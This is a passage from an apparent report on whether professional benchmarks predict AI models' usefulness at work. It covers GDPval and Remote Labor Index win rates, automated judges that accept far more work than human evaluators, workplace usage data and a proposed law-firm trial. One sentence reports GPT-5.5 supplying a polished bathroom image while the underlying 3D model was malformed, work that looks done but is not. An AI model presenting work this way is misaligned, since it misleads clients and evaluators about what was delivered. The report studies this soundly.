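GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of that difference must come from the kind of work, since models are better at memos and spreadsheets than at animation. A high win rate in one set of occupations is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do in another.

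The ranking of the models changes too. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on *Agents' Last Exam*, by a margin that could easily be chance, but Claude Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects. The second gap was 9.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so it is unlikely to be chance. Claude Fable 5 costs more to run, so its budget was $150 per project instead of $50, which may have helped it somewhat.

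Judge models would have accepted far more work than human evaluators did. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold to match human verdicts on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the human figure, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge can discover only by opening the 3D file in the right program. The automated judge's ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so the judge is much more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much work a client would accept.

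The time a project takes a person was not a reliable guide to whether a model could do it. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with length. Models fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and take only a few minutes to finish some that take a person hours. A manager therefore can't safely assume that a model that handles long legal tasks will also handle short design tasks.

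### What people do with the models at work

Data on how people use AI in their jobs is the evidence furthest from a benchmark. Wan and colleagues compared estimates of what models could do with what people used Claude for. For each task in the US government's list of occupations, they had a language model play a worker, break the task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. The estimated saving was at least 25% for 7,159 tasks, but 5,681 of these (79.4%) each made up less than 0.0025% of the work-related traffic on Claude's website.

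This shows that use lags well behind estimated capability, but it isn't evidence that the models do the work badly. Workers may use ChatGPT or a company's own tools instead of Claude. Some tasks belong to small occupations and might never reach the threshold even if everyone in the occupation used Claude for them. The time savings are also a model's estimates rather than measurements of real workers.

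The estimates do suggest why a capable model might not help. For taking restaurant reservations, an older method that rates the task as a whole predicted that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time. The step-by-step method predicted at most 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's waiting list can't update it. Apart from the inherent limits of chatbots, such as their inability to do physical work, Wan and colleagues identify privacy and proprietary systems as the main obstacles. GDPval excludes tasks that involve either, so a model could score 100% on it without overcoming the obstacles that matter most in many offices.

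In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge models' results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. From over 60,000 evaluations, they found that models mostly improve gradually across many kinds of work, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If so, a model that scores higher on a professional benchmark is probably better at many related tasks too. But the workers' ratings don't include the time it would take to check and correct a text before relying on it.

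Evidence on whether AI raises productivity is mixed. Wan and colleagues report that several studies of particular workplaces or groups of workers found meaningful gains, while a few found none, and that the effect on the whole economy has been fairly muted. Mercor's study of accountants could not measure a gain because the model alone scored 100%.

A trial that compares workers with and without an AI tool can show whether that tool helps. Researchers would have to vary the model to show whether benchmark scores predict the benefit. A law firm could randomly assign each new piece of work to one of several models with known scores on PRBench, APEX-Agents and a general exam. It would record the total hours, including review and correction, whether a partner was willing to send the result, and any mistakes found later. The professional benchmark would have been shown to be useful if its scores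 correctly predicted that a model would save more time than its general score suggested.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models at the usual level of significance, the number of pieces of work per model is roughly

16*σ*²/*δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the hours and *δ* is the difference to detect on the same scale. If *σ* is 0.6, a plausible value for work of uneven length, detecting a 10% saving in time takes about 500 pieces of work per model. A large firm could manage that within months, and many law firms already record their lawyers' hours for billing.
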